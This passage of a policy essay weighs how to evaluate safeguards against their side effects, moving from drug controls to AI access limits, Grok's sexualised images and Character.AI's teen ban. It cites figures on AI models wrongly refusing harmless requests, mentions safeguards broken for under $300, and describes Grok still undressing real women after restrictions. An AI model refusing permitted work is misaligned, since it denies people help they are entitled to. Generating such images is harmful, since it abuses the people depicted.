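Some researchers object that the move from painkillers to heroin began before 2010, and *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* reports limited and mixed evidence that new policies and pills caused it. Alpert and colleagues reply that heroin deaths began rising slowly around 2007, but that this can't explain why they suddenly accelerated in 2010. That seems right, although an earlier start suggests that some users would have switched anyway.

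Another objection is that state averages don't show what individuals did. Pain News Network's *Did OxyContin's Reformulation Really Lead to More Heroin Use?* adds that many overdose victims have several drugs in their bodies and that states differ in how they report those drugs. Differences that stay constant would not produce a sudden change in 2010, but they make it harder to assign each death to one drug.

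The crackdown on Florida's pill mills is another possible explanation for part of the rise in heroin deaths. Between August 2010 and the end of 2014, heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold in the states whose residents had used the mills most, compared with 3.5-fold elsewhere. Evans and colleagues calculated from this difference that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the high-use states.

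In 2020, the FDA's advisers voted that the new OxyContin pill seemed to have reduced snorting and injecting, as it was designed to do. But they also voted that the data did not show less abuse overall or fewer overdoses (Los Angeles Times, *Revamped OxyContin hasn’t curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say*, 2020).

The long-run effect could be better, because people who never start crushing pills won't later switch from them to heroin. Evans and colleagues roughly estimated that this might eventually prevent 120 deaths a year. They assumed that heroin would get no deadlier, but dealers had begun mixing it with fentanyl by 2013.

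### Suicide warnings on antidepressants

With OxyContin, most of the doubt is about diversion. With antidepressants, it is about the harm that a safeguard adds.

In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 short trials of antidepressants in about 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo, and nobody died by suicide. The FDA ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and extended it to young adults in 2007. The agency wanted doctors to watch young patients closely at the start of treatment. The danger was that doctors and parents would avoid the drugs and untreated depression would lead to more suicides than the warning prevented.

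Early evidence for that fear was weaker than it seemed. Gibbons, Brown and colleagues (2007) reported that the suicide rate among young Americans rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004, as regulators began to issue warnings. But most of the fall in prescribing came after 2004, so it could hardly have caused that rise.

In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) applied an interrupted time series analysis to the records of 11 American health plans, comparing the second year after the warnings with the earlier trend.

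| Age | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs | Deaths by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | Down 31% | Up 22% | No clear change |
| 18–29 | Down 24% | Up 34% | No clear change |
| 30–64 | Down 15% | No clear change | No clear change |

Antidepressant use also fell among older adults, whom the warnings did not target. If older adults are a fair comparison group, about half of the fall among adolescents had causes other than the warnings. But the comparison may not be fair, because alarming news stories could have discouraged adults from taking the drugs too.

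The main dispute is about poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which Lu and colleagues used as a proxy for attempted suicide because insurance records often don't show whether an injury was deliberate. Critics replied that this proxy misses most attempts and includes some accidents and recreational overdoses. They also pointed to national surveys and hospital data that showed no similar rise. The increase in poisonings was small in absolute terms, at about two per 100,000 adolescents.

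In 2024 Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues published a systematic review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*. They found 34 studies and based their conclusions on the 11 with designs that could detect an abrupt change. In these studies, doctor visits for depression, diagnoses and treatment fell after the warnings, while poisonings and suicides rose. The reviewers found little sign that doctors had begun to monitor patients more closely, and they urged the FDA to consider replacing the boxed warning with an ordinary one.

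There is strong evidence that the warnings reduced treatment, because several kinds of records changed in the same direction at about the same time, but weaker evidence that they increased suicides. Suicide is rare enough that one or two unusual years can change a trend, and youth suicide kept rising in the 2010s even though antidepressant prescribing had recovered. Some of the reviewers, including Soumerai, had also worked on the 2014 study, so the review isn't a fully independent check.

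*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) defended the warning by arguing that randomised trials are better evidence than population trends. Trials are better evidence of what the drugs do to people who take them, but they can't measure the warning's effect on people who never get treatment, and the case against the warning depends on that effect.

### What access programmes cost patients and doctors

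A restricted programme can block treatment that a warning would only discourage. Before the FDA ended the clozapine programme, the manufacturers estimated that full enforcement could withhold or delay treatment for over 45,000 patients a year. Just under 148,000 Americans filled a clozapine prescription at an outpatient pharmacy in 2023, so this would have been roughly three in ten of them. The estimate doesn't separate a one-day delay from the loss of treatment, and doctors might have submitted more paperwork if they had known pharmacies would refuse the drug without it.

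Losing access to clozapine can be dangerous. The FDA describes a trial that randomly assigned 956 patients at high risk of suicide to clozapine or olanzapine. Within two years, 24% of the clozapine group made a serious suicide attempt or needed hospital care to prevent one, compared with 32% of the olanzapine group. If a programme led 1,000 such patients to take olanzapine instead of clozapine, about 80 more of them would have one of these outcomes, with a margin of error from 20 to 140. In the Veterans Affairs study, about four in every 1,000 new clozapine patients developed severe neutropenia within a year. The two harms are not equally grave, but a programme that deterred even a modest share of high-risk patients from taking clozapine could lose much of its benefit.

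Nobody knows how many patients the programme deterred from taking clozapine. According to the FDA, only 12% to 18% of Americans with treatment-resistant schizophrenia take it. Doctors also avoid it because it has other side effects, they lack experience with it, and patients dislike the frequent blood tests, which they need with or without a REMS.

*Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 196 doctors who prescribed clozapine. Of these, 71% said the testing requirement burdened patients and 60% said it often delayed treatment. Yet about two-thirds thought the programme's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

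That favourable verdict comes only from doctors who had accepted the programme's burden, because the sample excluded any who found it so tiresome that they never prescribed clozapine. Pink Sheet's *Beyond The REMS* reports that the FDA's advisers and patient advocates raised this problem, and said the FDA and manufacturers should also have surveyed people who did not prescribe or use the drug.

Patients in other programmes also had mixed feelings. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 63 patients and caregivers about natalizumab, riociguat, sodium oxybate and vigabatrin. About 54% had trouble getting the drug for reasons other than insurance. One woman waited almost a month for riociguat while she and her doctor signed forms and she looked for a certified pharmacy. A natalizumab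 patient could not get infusions without changing doctors because hers had not joined the programme.

Of the people interviewed, 57% worried about privacy, since some programmes required patients to let the manufacturer see their medical information. Others were reassured that somebody was monitoring them and were more willing to start treatment. A safeguard can therefore encourage some legitimate use while obstructing other legitimate use, and an evaluator should count both. But everyone interviewed had obtained the drug or cared for someone who had, so these interviews also missed patients who gave up trying to get it.

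The amount of paperwork for doctors varied widely. In Sarpatwari and colleagues' interviews with 31 physicians, one said the natalizumab forms took about a minute, while another said the vigabatrin programme doubled the work. Several relied on staff to handle the paperwork. A small clinic without such staff may choose another drug.

### Where blocked AI users can go

Someone whom an AI company turns away can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can check their identity or close their account. They can also go to a provider with weaker safeguards. In tests, FAR.AI broke the safeguards on two leading models for under $300. Or they can buy access to the restricted model from someone who has an account.

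The formula has to treat resold accounts separately. The buyer is still using the restricted model, so the safeguard has failed to block him and the harm he causes doesn't belong in B. A company makes two errors in its own favour if it counts him as blocked when it refuses his application and then as an honest customer when he uses the resold account.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack.

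This is good evidence that attackers use the substitutes and find them adequate for routine work. It doesn't show how many of them first tried a restricted model and were refused, which an evaluator needs to know to estimate d. Some may have chosen an open model because it was cheap. The report also suggests that r depends on the task. An open model may be nearly as useful as the best restricted one for a routine attack on an unpatched system, but much less useful for finding a flaw that nobody knows about.

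AI companies face the same uncertainty when they disrupt criminal networks, because they can rarely see whether a network they have expelled carried on elsewhere.

### Legitimate users whom AI safeguards turn away

Wrongful refusals are easiest to find with harmless requests that look dangerous. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 of them for a test called *XSTest*, including a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, now a very old model, refused 38% of them when given its standard safety instructions. Because the requests were designed to mislead, this figure is weak evidence of how often it refused ordinary users.

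Real traffic gives a better estimate of the everyday burden. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that a set of Anthropic's filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary conversations, equivalent to 3,800 extra refusals per million. This average does not show whether the extra refusals are concentrated in one group. If biologists accounted for 1% of conversations and received all of the extra refusals, the filters would cause refusals in 38% of their conversations.

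A refusal does little harm if the user can rephrase the question or get an adequate answer from an older model, but it does more harm when the user is a security team trying to stop an attack in progress.

Vetted access is supposed to spare such people, but a skilled researcher without an organisation's backing can't get beyond the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme. The rules don't show how many capable defenders this excludes or which flaws they would have found.

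Usage policies can also deter people who test the safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that providers' terms forbid much of what independent safety researchers do, and that fear of losing their accounts discourages some of them. They proposed that companies promise not to punish research done in good faith. As with clozapine, a survey of current users would miss the researchers who had been deterred.

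To measure the harm from lost use, an evaluator has to estimate how much harm that use would have prevented. Suppose a programme excludes 1,000 competent defenders, each of whom would have found two serious flaws a year with the model. Other people or tools find half of those flaws anyway, and 1% of the rest lead to a break-in. The programme then adds ten break-ins a year (1,000 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.01), which would be the A in the formula.

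Honest users may have fewer substitutes than criminals do. A hospital's security team won't buy a stolen account, and its lawyers may forbid it to run an unfamiliar open model on patient data. A safeguard can therefore slow defenders more than attackers, even if it blocks far more attackers than defenders.

### Measuring displacement

The OxyContin studies succeeded because the economists counted deaths from heroin and other drugs as well as from reformulated OxyContin. An AI evaluator similarly has to measure harm across the whole market. In this invented example, one company introduces an identity check, and investigators trace frauds to the tools the fraudsters used.

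| Tool used | Frauds a month before the check | Frauds a month after |
|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 100 | 40 |
| Other providers' models | 150 | 180 |
| Open-weight models | 50 | 68 |
| Total | 300 | 288 |

The company sees 60 fewer frauds. If nothing else changed, 48 of them moved to other tools and the check prevented only 12, so d × r is 0.8. Victim surveys and police or bank records can supply the total number of frauds, even though investigators often can't tell which tool a fraudster used.

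Other factors that affect total fraud usually change too, so the evaluator needs a comparison for the total as well. Following the method of Alpert and colleagues, the evaluator could rank types of fraud, or languages, by how heavily fraudsters relied on the restricted model beforehand. If the check works, total fraud should fall most, or rise least, where that reliance was greatest. If only the mix of tools changes there, the fraudsters have switched to other tools.

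Market totals automatically include displacement, but small effects are hard to detect in them. In the example, the check reduced total fraud by 4%, which ordinary monthly variation could easily hide. Alpert and colleagues had the same difficulty. Their result was clear for heroin deaths but unclear for all overdoses.

The evaluator should therefore also sample the substitutes. Researchers could try to buy resold access and record the price, the delay and whether the seller delivers the promised model. If the price jumps when a company tightens its checks, resold access has probably become scarcer or more sought after. Investigators at several companies could also agree to look for the same expelled networks and report how many reappear within three months. That would give a minimum for d, since investigators will fail to recognise some networks that return.

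Measuring r requires an uplift study that also tests the substitutes. Suppose volunteers complete a task 40% of the time with the restricted model, 30% with the best open model and 10% with the internet alone. The open model is then 75% as useful as the restricted one, and the internet is 25% as useful. If 50% of the blocked users turn to the open model, 30% use the internet alone and 20% give up, the harm that happens anyway is 45% of the harm blocked (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). This estimate has the same weaknesses as any uplift study.

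The evaluator would have to repeat the study whenever a better open model appeared. If the next model raised the success rate to 40%, the share of harm that happened anyway would rise from 45% to 57.5%, even though the company had not changed its safeguard.

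## Evaluating AI access controls and usage policies

Measuring displacement requires data from the whole market, but an evaluator also needs a comparison that suits the safeguard. AI companies offer few examples to follow. GovAI points out that current evaluations focus on models and their filters, and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

### A method for each safeguard

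| Safeguard | Outcome to measure | Best available comparison | Data needed | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access for cyber work | Break-ins of the kinds the model makes easier | Countries that get the vetting programme first, in random order, against those still waiting | Insurers' or police records | Attackers use stolen or resold accounts |
| Vetted access for biology | Impostors who pass the check; dangerous requests from approved users | Test applicants with false papers, under the old and new checks | Results of test applications; audits of approved accounts | Real impostors may be more skilled than the testers |
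| Staged release | Misuse per 1,000 applicants | Applicants who win early access in a lottery, against those who lose | Usage logs and a fixed definition of misuse | Without a lottery, the most trustworthy people get in first |
| Age limit | Distress or self-harm among everyone near the limit, including people who left | People just under and just over the limit, before and after it starts | Surveys or health records with dates of birth | False ages, and moves to other services |
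| Usage policy with account bans | Further misuse by the same people, on any account | Accounts just above and just below the score that triggers a ban | Links between old and new accounts | The company doesn't recognise people who return |
| Output filter | Harmful tasks that users complete | Small random changes to the filter's threshold; user studies with and without the filter | Usage logs, expert labels and results with other tools | Attackers adapt after the test |

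Evaluators study age limits and account bans with a method called regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Someone who turns 18 next month differs little from someone who turned 18 last month, but an age limit of 18 shuts out only the younger one.

Bans can be evaluated the same way if a company closes every account whose misuse score reaches a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 80, and an evaluator follows the owners of 1,000 accounts that scored 78 or 79 and 1,000 that scored 80 or 81. Within three months, 300 owners in the lower group misuse the model again, as do 180 of the banned owners, using new accounts. The bans have reduced repeat misuse by 40%. A company that looked only at the accounts it had closed would find no further misuse and might claim a 100% reduction.

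The 40% estimate applies only near the cut-off. A professional with a score of 99 may be more likely to return than an amateur who scored 80. The estimate also depends on the company recognising people who come back, because each return it misses makes the bans look more effective.

### X's restrictions on Grok

The restrictions that the social network X placed on the chatbot Grok in January 2026 are the closest thing to a natural experiment on an AI safeguard, meaning a change that researchers can study as if they had arranged it. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and has a public account on X, where it posts images that people request. In late December, users began asking it to undress women in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before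 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine days, and estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

On 8 January, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that it had stopped all users from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026).

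AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had sampled 20,000 of the account's images between 25 December and 1 January, and 53% showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). A fall that large in two weeks is good evidence that X's measures changed what the account produced. The surge after 31 December can't fully explain the high starting figure, because most of the first sampling period came before it.

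It is less clear which measure lowered the sexualised share of images. When AI Forensics took its second sample, the subscriber limit was in force and X was only just announcing the technical block. A subscriber limit reduces the number of images, but it lowers the sexualised share only if sexualised images make up a smaller proportion of subscribers' requests than of other users' requests. X may therefore have switched on the block before announcing it. Public outrage may also have discouraged some users from requesting sexualised images.

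The number of sexualised images probably fell further than their share. Verified users, who pay, had made 22% of the images before the limit. If they kept making images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed, the account would have produced 22% as many images as before, and about 4% as many with people in minimal attire (0.22 × 10 / 53).

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, measured how much abuse remained. They collected two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and analysed the 50,041 with Grok-made images that were still available. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 (3.05% of those analysed) a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one. In another 1,436 conversations the images were missing, perhaps because moderators had removed some of them.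 If all of those were abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

The 53% and 3% figures don't show that abuse fell, because they measure different things. AI Forensics counted anyone in minimal attire, whether or not the person had consented, while Fontana and colleagues counted only successful requests to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues also had no sample from before the restrictions, and acknowledge that they can't tell whether the rate had gone up or down.

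A narrow rule can also change the form of the abuse. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. An evaluator who searched only for bikinis would have judged the restriction almost completely successful.

The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test by nine reporters. According to the security company Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of their 55 prompts (82%), and for 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. The drop could easily be due to chance in samples this small. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, the reporters found that the public account had improved but the chatbot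 still produced such images.

AI Forensics also examined 2,000 conversations from Grok's separate image tool in mid-January, and the overwhelming majority involved nudity or sexual activity. It gave no comparable earlier figure, so it is unclear how much of this abuse had moved there from X. The evidence supports a large reduction on X's public account but provides little information about the total amount of abuse.

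### Blocks in single countries

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. Malaysia lifted its block after receiving confirmation of additional safeguards, according to Particle's news summary *Watchdog Says Grok Generated 3 Million Sexualized Images in 11 Days*. X itself blocked some image requests by location, including in the UK.

These differences between countries could support a difference-in-differences study, but nobody appears to have published one. The evaluator would have to decide whether to count images by the country of the requester or of the person depicted. A Malaysian block stops people in Malaysia from using Grok, but someone abroad can still use it on a Malaysian woman's photograph. If the evaluator counted by requester, the study would miss images made abroad and overstate how well the block protected local women. Counting by the person depicted would include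 those images, but would understate how well the block worked on local users.

The evaluator would also have to check that the block worked. TechSpot (2026) cites a report by The Verge that people in the UK could still use free accounts to undress real women in images. If a block is incomplete, comparing countries measures the effect of announcing and partly enforcing it, which may be much smaller than the effect of a complete block.

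### Character.AI's limit on under-18s

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 and introduce a new age-checking system (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). In the meantime it limited these users to two hours a day.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how Character.AI's age limit affected teenagers. Website traffic can't supply one because, as Sherwood News' *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* notes, the traffic tracker Similarweb doesn't separate out users under 18. The company's own count of minors could also mislead, because it would miss a 16-year-old who passes as 19 and keeps using the service. The day after the limit was announced, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI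 Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that as the popular platforms became stricter, some banned users looked for less restricted ones, including dozens of small home-made services. This shows that displacement happened, but not how common it was. The Bureau's figure of up to 90 million monthly visits from the UK to companion platforms doesn't measure this either, because it covers users of all ages, many of whom had never been banned.

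The limit may also have caused harm. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned beforehand that teenagers who lost a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Sherwood News reports that Character.AI let some heavy users continue with hour-long chats for a few more weeks. If the company had chosen these users at random from all its heavy users, an evaluator could have compared distress in the two groups to test whether a gradual end was safer. Because it gave the extra time to selected heavy users, comparing them with other teenagers would mostly show who had been more attached to the characters.

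The effect of the age limit would probably be too small to detect in national health records. Suppose 4% of 17-year-olds used the service, their risk of self-harm was average, and losing access reduced that risk by a quarter. Self-harm among all 17-year-olds would fall by only 1%. An evaluator would do better to recruit young users before the limit starts and follow them after they leave, including their use of other services.

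### Account bans and closed communities

There is little direct evidence on banning AI users, but the Grok data give a rough idea of what bans could achieve. The 1,526 abusive conversations came from 839 users. The 170 users who had more than one accounted for 56% of the conversations, and the nine most active users accounted for 20%.

If X had banned each user immediately after their first recorded case, and none had opened a new account, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The other 839 were first cases, which a ban can prevent only by deterring people in advance. The true share could be higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of each user's activity and some apparent first cases were probably repeats.

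The closure of MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images or videos of real people), provides better evidence on what banned people do next. The site shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied three other forums over 48 weeks. For each forum, it used sections devoted to other kinds of pornography to build a synthetic control, an estimate of how the deepfake section would have grown without the law and the closure.

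| Section | Extra posts a week | Rank among sections tested |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, website A | 737 | 1st of 27 |
| AI-generated images, website B | 103 | 1st of 51 |
| Fakes, website B | 17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Celebrities, website B | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| Requests, 4chan | 3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The ranks come from repeating the calculation for each of the other sections. Ranking first of 51 would happen by chance about 2% of the time, but ranking first of 10 would happen 10% of the time, so the 4chan result, though large, is statistically the weakest of the three that ranked first.

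Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between platforms. Their results are strong evidence that deepfake sharing did not collapse overall, but weaker evidence that the extra posts came from people who had left MrDeepfakes. That site had received fewer than 50,000 posts in its history, an average of under 200 a week, so its former users can hardly account for all of the growth elsewhere. AI image tools were also improving in 2025, which would increase posting in deepfake sections but not in the older genres used for comparison. On website A, the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote.

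Studies of banned communities on Reddit and other social networks have had mixed results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some in which bans reduced activity and toxic language on the original platform, and others in which users moved to less visible places and remained active. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned the main deepfake forum on its site.

These findings apply best to AI misusers who depend on one another, such as the customers of a reseller. Closing a community takes away an audience, which a lone fraudster doesn't need. But a new forum is much easier to set up than a new frontier model, so an AI ban could work better than a forum ban if no other model is as useful. Researchers can look for banned forum members elsewhere because forum posts are public, whereas a fraudster who changes AI provider leaves no public trail.

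### A full design for vetted access

A company could get much better evidence by planning the evaluation before it introduces the control. Suppose it sells an AI agent that tests computer systems for flaws over the internet. Anyone can sign up, and criminals are using the agent to break into small firms. The company wants to restrict the agent to vetted users but has too few reviewers to start everywhere at once.

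The company therefore opens its vetting programme to 30 countries in three stages, three months apart, and draws lots to choose ten countries for each stage. Once the programme opens in a country, only vetted users can direct the agent at systems there. The rule depends on the target's location because attackers can easily disguise their own. The company publicly registers this plan before the first stage.

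| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Monthly break-ins per 1,000 insured small firms through software flaws published in the previous 30 days, whatever tool the attacker used |
| Data | Claims records that insurers send directly to an outside evaluator |
| Comparison group | Countries still waiting for the programme |
| Success | Break-ins at least 10% lower than in the comparison group, with a margin of error that excludes zero |
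| Ending the control | The margin of error excludes a reduction of 10% or more |
| Any other result | Inconclusive; keep the control and repeat the study with the next model |
| Early stop | An outside board can open the programme everywhere if waiting countries are clearly worse off |
| Secondary outcomes | Waiting times for honest applicants, wrongful refusals, and how quickly firms repair flaws |

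The company chooses 10% because it has calculated that a smaller reduction wouldn't justify delaying honest users and the cost of the checks. The comparison lasts six months, until the last ten countries join.

Changes in break-ins would differ between countries even without the programme. If these changes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across countries, comparing ten countries with twenty gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way after three months. The second three months would narrow the margin to about 8 points if the two periods vary independently.

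With that margin, an estimated reduction of 15% means the true reduction is probably between 7% and 23%, so the programme succeeds. An estimate of 1% gives a range from a 7% increase to a 9% reduction, which excludes a 10% reduction, so the company ends the control. An estimate of 5% is inconclusive because the range runs from a 3% increase to a 13% reduction. Without the registered rule, the company could call that last result encouraging if it liked the programme, or a failure if it wanted to save money.

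Because the insurers record every break-in, the outcome includes break-ins by attackers who switch to another AI model. But some attackers may keep using the agent and switch to victims in waiting countries. That would raise the number of break-ins in the comparison group and make the programme look more effective than it is. To detect this, the evaluator can check whether break-ins rise more in waiting countries that share a language with the first ten than in those that don't.

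If the company releases a stronger model during the study, it should release it in all 30 countries on the same day. The comparison would then remain fair, although the result would apply to a mixture of the two models.

Even clear evidence that the checks did not reduce the harm the study measured would justify dropping them only for that harm. An agent that can break into a small firm might also be able to shut down a power grid, and six months of insurance claims contain almost no information about that risk.

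### Harms too rare to count

For common harms such as fraud, break-ins and sexualised images, companies can estimate effects with designs like this one. But an attack with a biological weapon may never happen, with or without a safeguard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents. Some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn this way.

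An evaluator can still study precursors and near misses. A precursor is an early step towards harm, such as a false application to a programme for biologists. In a near miss, someone gets past one safeguard but another stops them. Near misses are more informative if the company records which safeguard failed and which one worked. If investigators found ten people seeking help with a weapon, and the filter had missed eight of them, the company would know that it was depending on its investigators, but not how many people both the filter and the investigators had missed.

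Companies often have to act before they have evidence of harm. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. This precaution was reasonable, but the same argument could justify almost any restriction, since no test can rule out every danger. Companies therefore also need a way to decide when a safeguard's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

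One way is to calculate how much the safeguard would have to achieve to be worthwhile:

Break-even reduction in yearly risk = yearly cost of the safeguard / damage from one attack

Suppose a filter costs $50 million a year, including the cost to honest users, and an attack would do $100 billion of damage. The filter is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of an attack by at least one in 2,000. If the chance without the filter is one in 1,000, the filter has to cut it by at least half. If the chance is one in 10,000, even a perfect filter would cost more than it saved.

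Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance of an attack, so this calculation won't always give a clear answer. But the company can use it to work out what evidence it needs. In the first case, it needs evidence that the model makes an attack substantially easier than other tools do, and that the filter would stop attackers or delay them long enough to prevent half of the expected harm. User studies can help with the first point and attack tests with the second. The company needs much weaker evidence for a cheap safeguard that places a small burden on users than for one that excludes thousands of biologists.

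The protection may also be temporary. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, even a perfect filter on a closed model delays access to a dangerous ability by only months. The delay is valuable if governments use it to prepare, but a company shouldn't count the benefit as permanent.

### What the law requires

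The European Union's AI Act sets obligations for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic (very large-scale) risk. Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the code's requirement that companies define measurable risk tiers based on what their models can do. Under the code, safeguards should also withstand deliberate attacks. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

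California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous abilities, reviews whether its mitigations are adequate and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises little is therefore hard to penalise. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

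None of the three sets a figure for how much harm a safeguard must prevent. They leave companies to choose their own standards in their frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. No framework contained proof that its deployment measures met the company's own thresholds, and the best score on that criterion was 25%. None set a measurable threshold for deployment safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Only OpenAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, described any outside verification of these safeguards, and both left it optional.

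The review covers written commitments, so a company that tests its safeguards thoroughly but doesn't promise to could still score badly. Companies have also revised their frameworks since the review. The missing thresholds are still a serious weakness, because without them no test result counts as a failure. American drug regulators, by contrast, agreed with the fentanyl manufacturers beforehand that 65% of doctors should know the rules, though this turned out to be a poor measure.

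### Independent review and access to data

Few companies promise to let outsiders repeat their tests of safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the 12 frameworks 10% or less for this commitment. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, for committing to share its evaluation materials publicly. OpenAI scored 25% because it promised to work with outside testers only where it considers this necessary and good testing is available.

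Researchers without a company's cooperation can get much less data. Fontana and colleagues applied to X for public data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data for studying systemic risks, but X refused. They then risked a ban by collecting the conversations through ten accounts created for the purpose, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules. The best independent figures on abuse after the Grok restrictions come from this work. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

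Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how a filter fails would help people defeat it, and usage logs contain private conversations. Companies also have commercial interests to protect, since a bad result could drive away customers or help someone suing them. Security and privacy justify withholding prompts and conversations, but not error rates, sample sizes or the number of people harmed.

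Researchers who study abuse already separate what they publish from what they share only with vetted researchers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro published their data and code without naming two of the forums, and they offer the names to researchers whose identity and purpose they have checked. An AI company could likewise publish its totals and methods, and let vetted evaluators examine the conversations on its secure computers.

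Companies can't solve the problem of testing models for child sexual abuse material by becoming more open, because the law limits who can hold such material. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI developers can use digital fingerprints of known images but generally can't keep the images themselves. Reporting hotlines can hold the images but can't test whether a model would generate more. In the United States, only law enforcement can run that test, and it may lack the money or expertise. The paper recommends that governments let vetted institutions carry out narrow, secure tests.

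An evaluator with full access also needs the freedom to publish unfavorable findings. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined commits the company to letting outside evaluators publish without interference. A contract could give the evaluator final control over the conclusions and let the company remove only specified security details and personal data. The evaluator should then state whether the removed material would change a reader's view of the safeguard.
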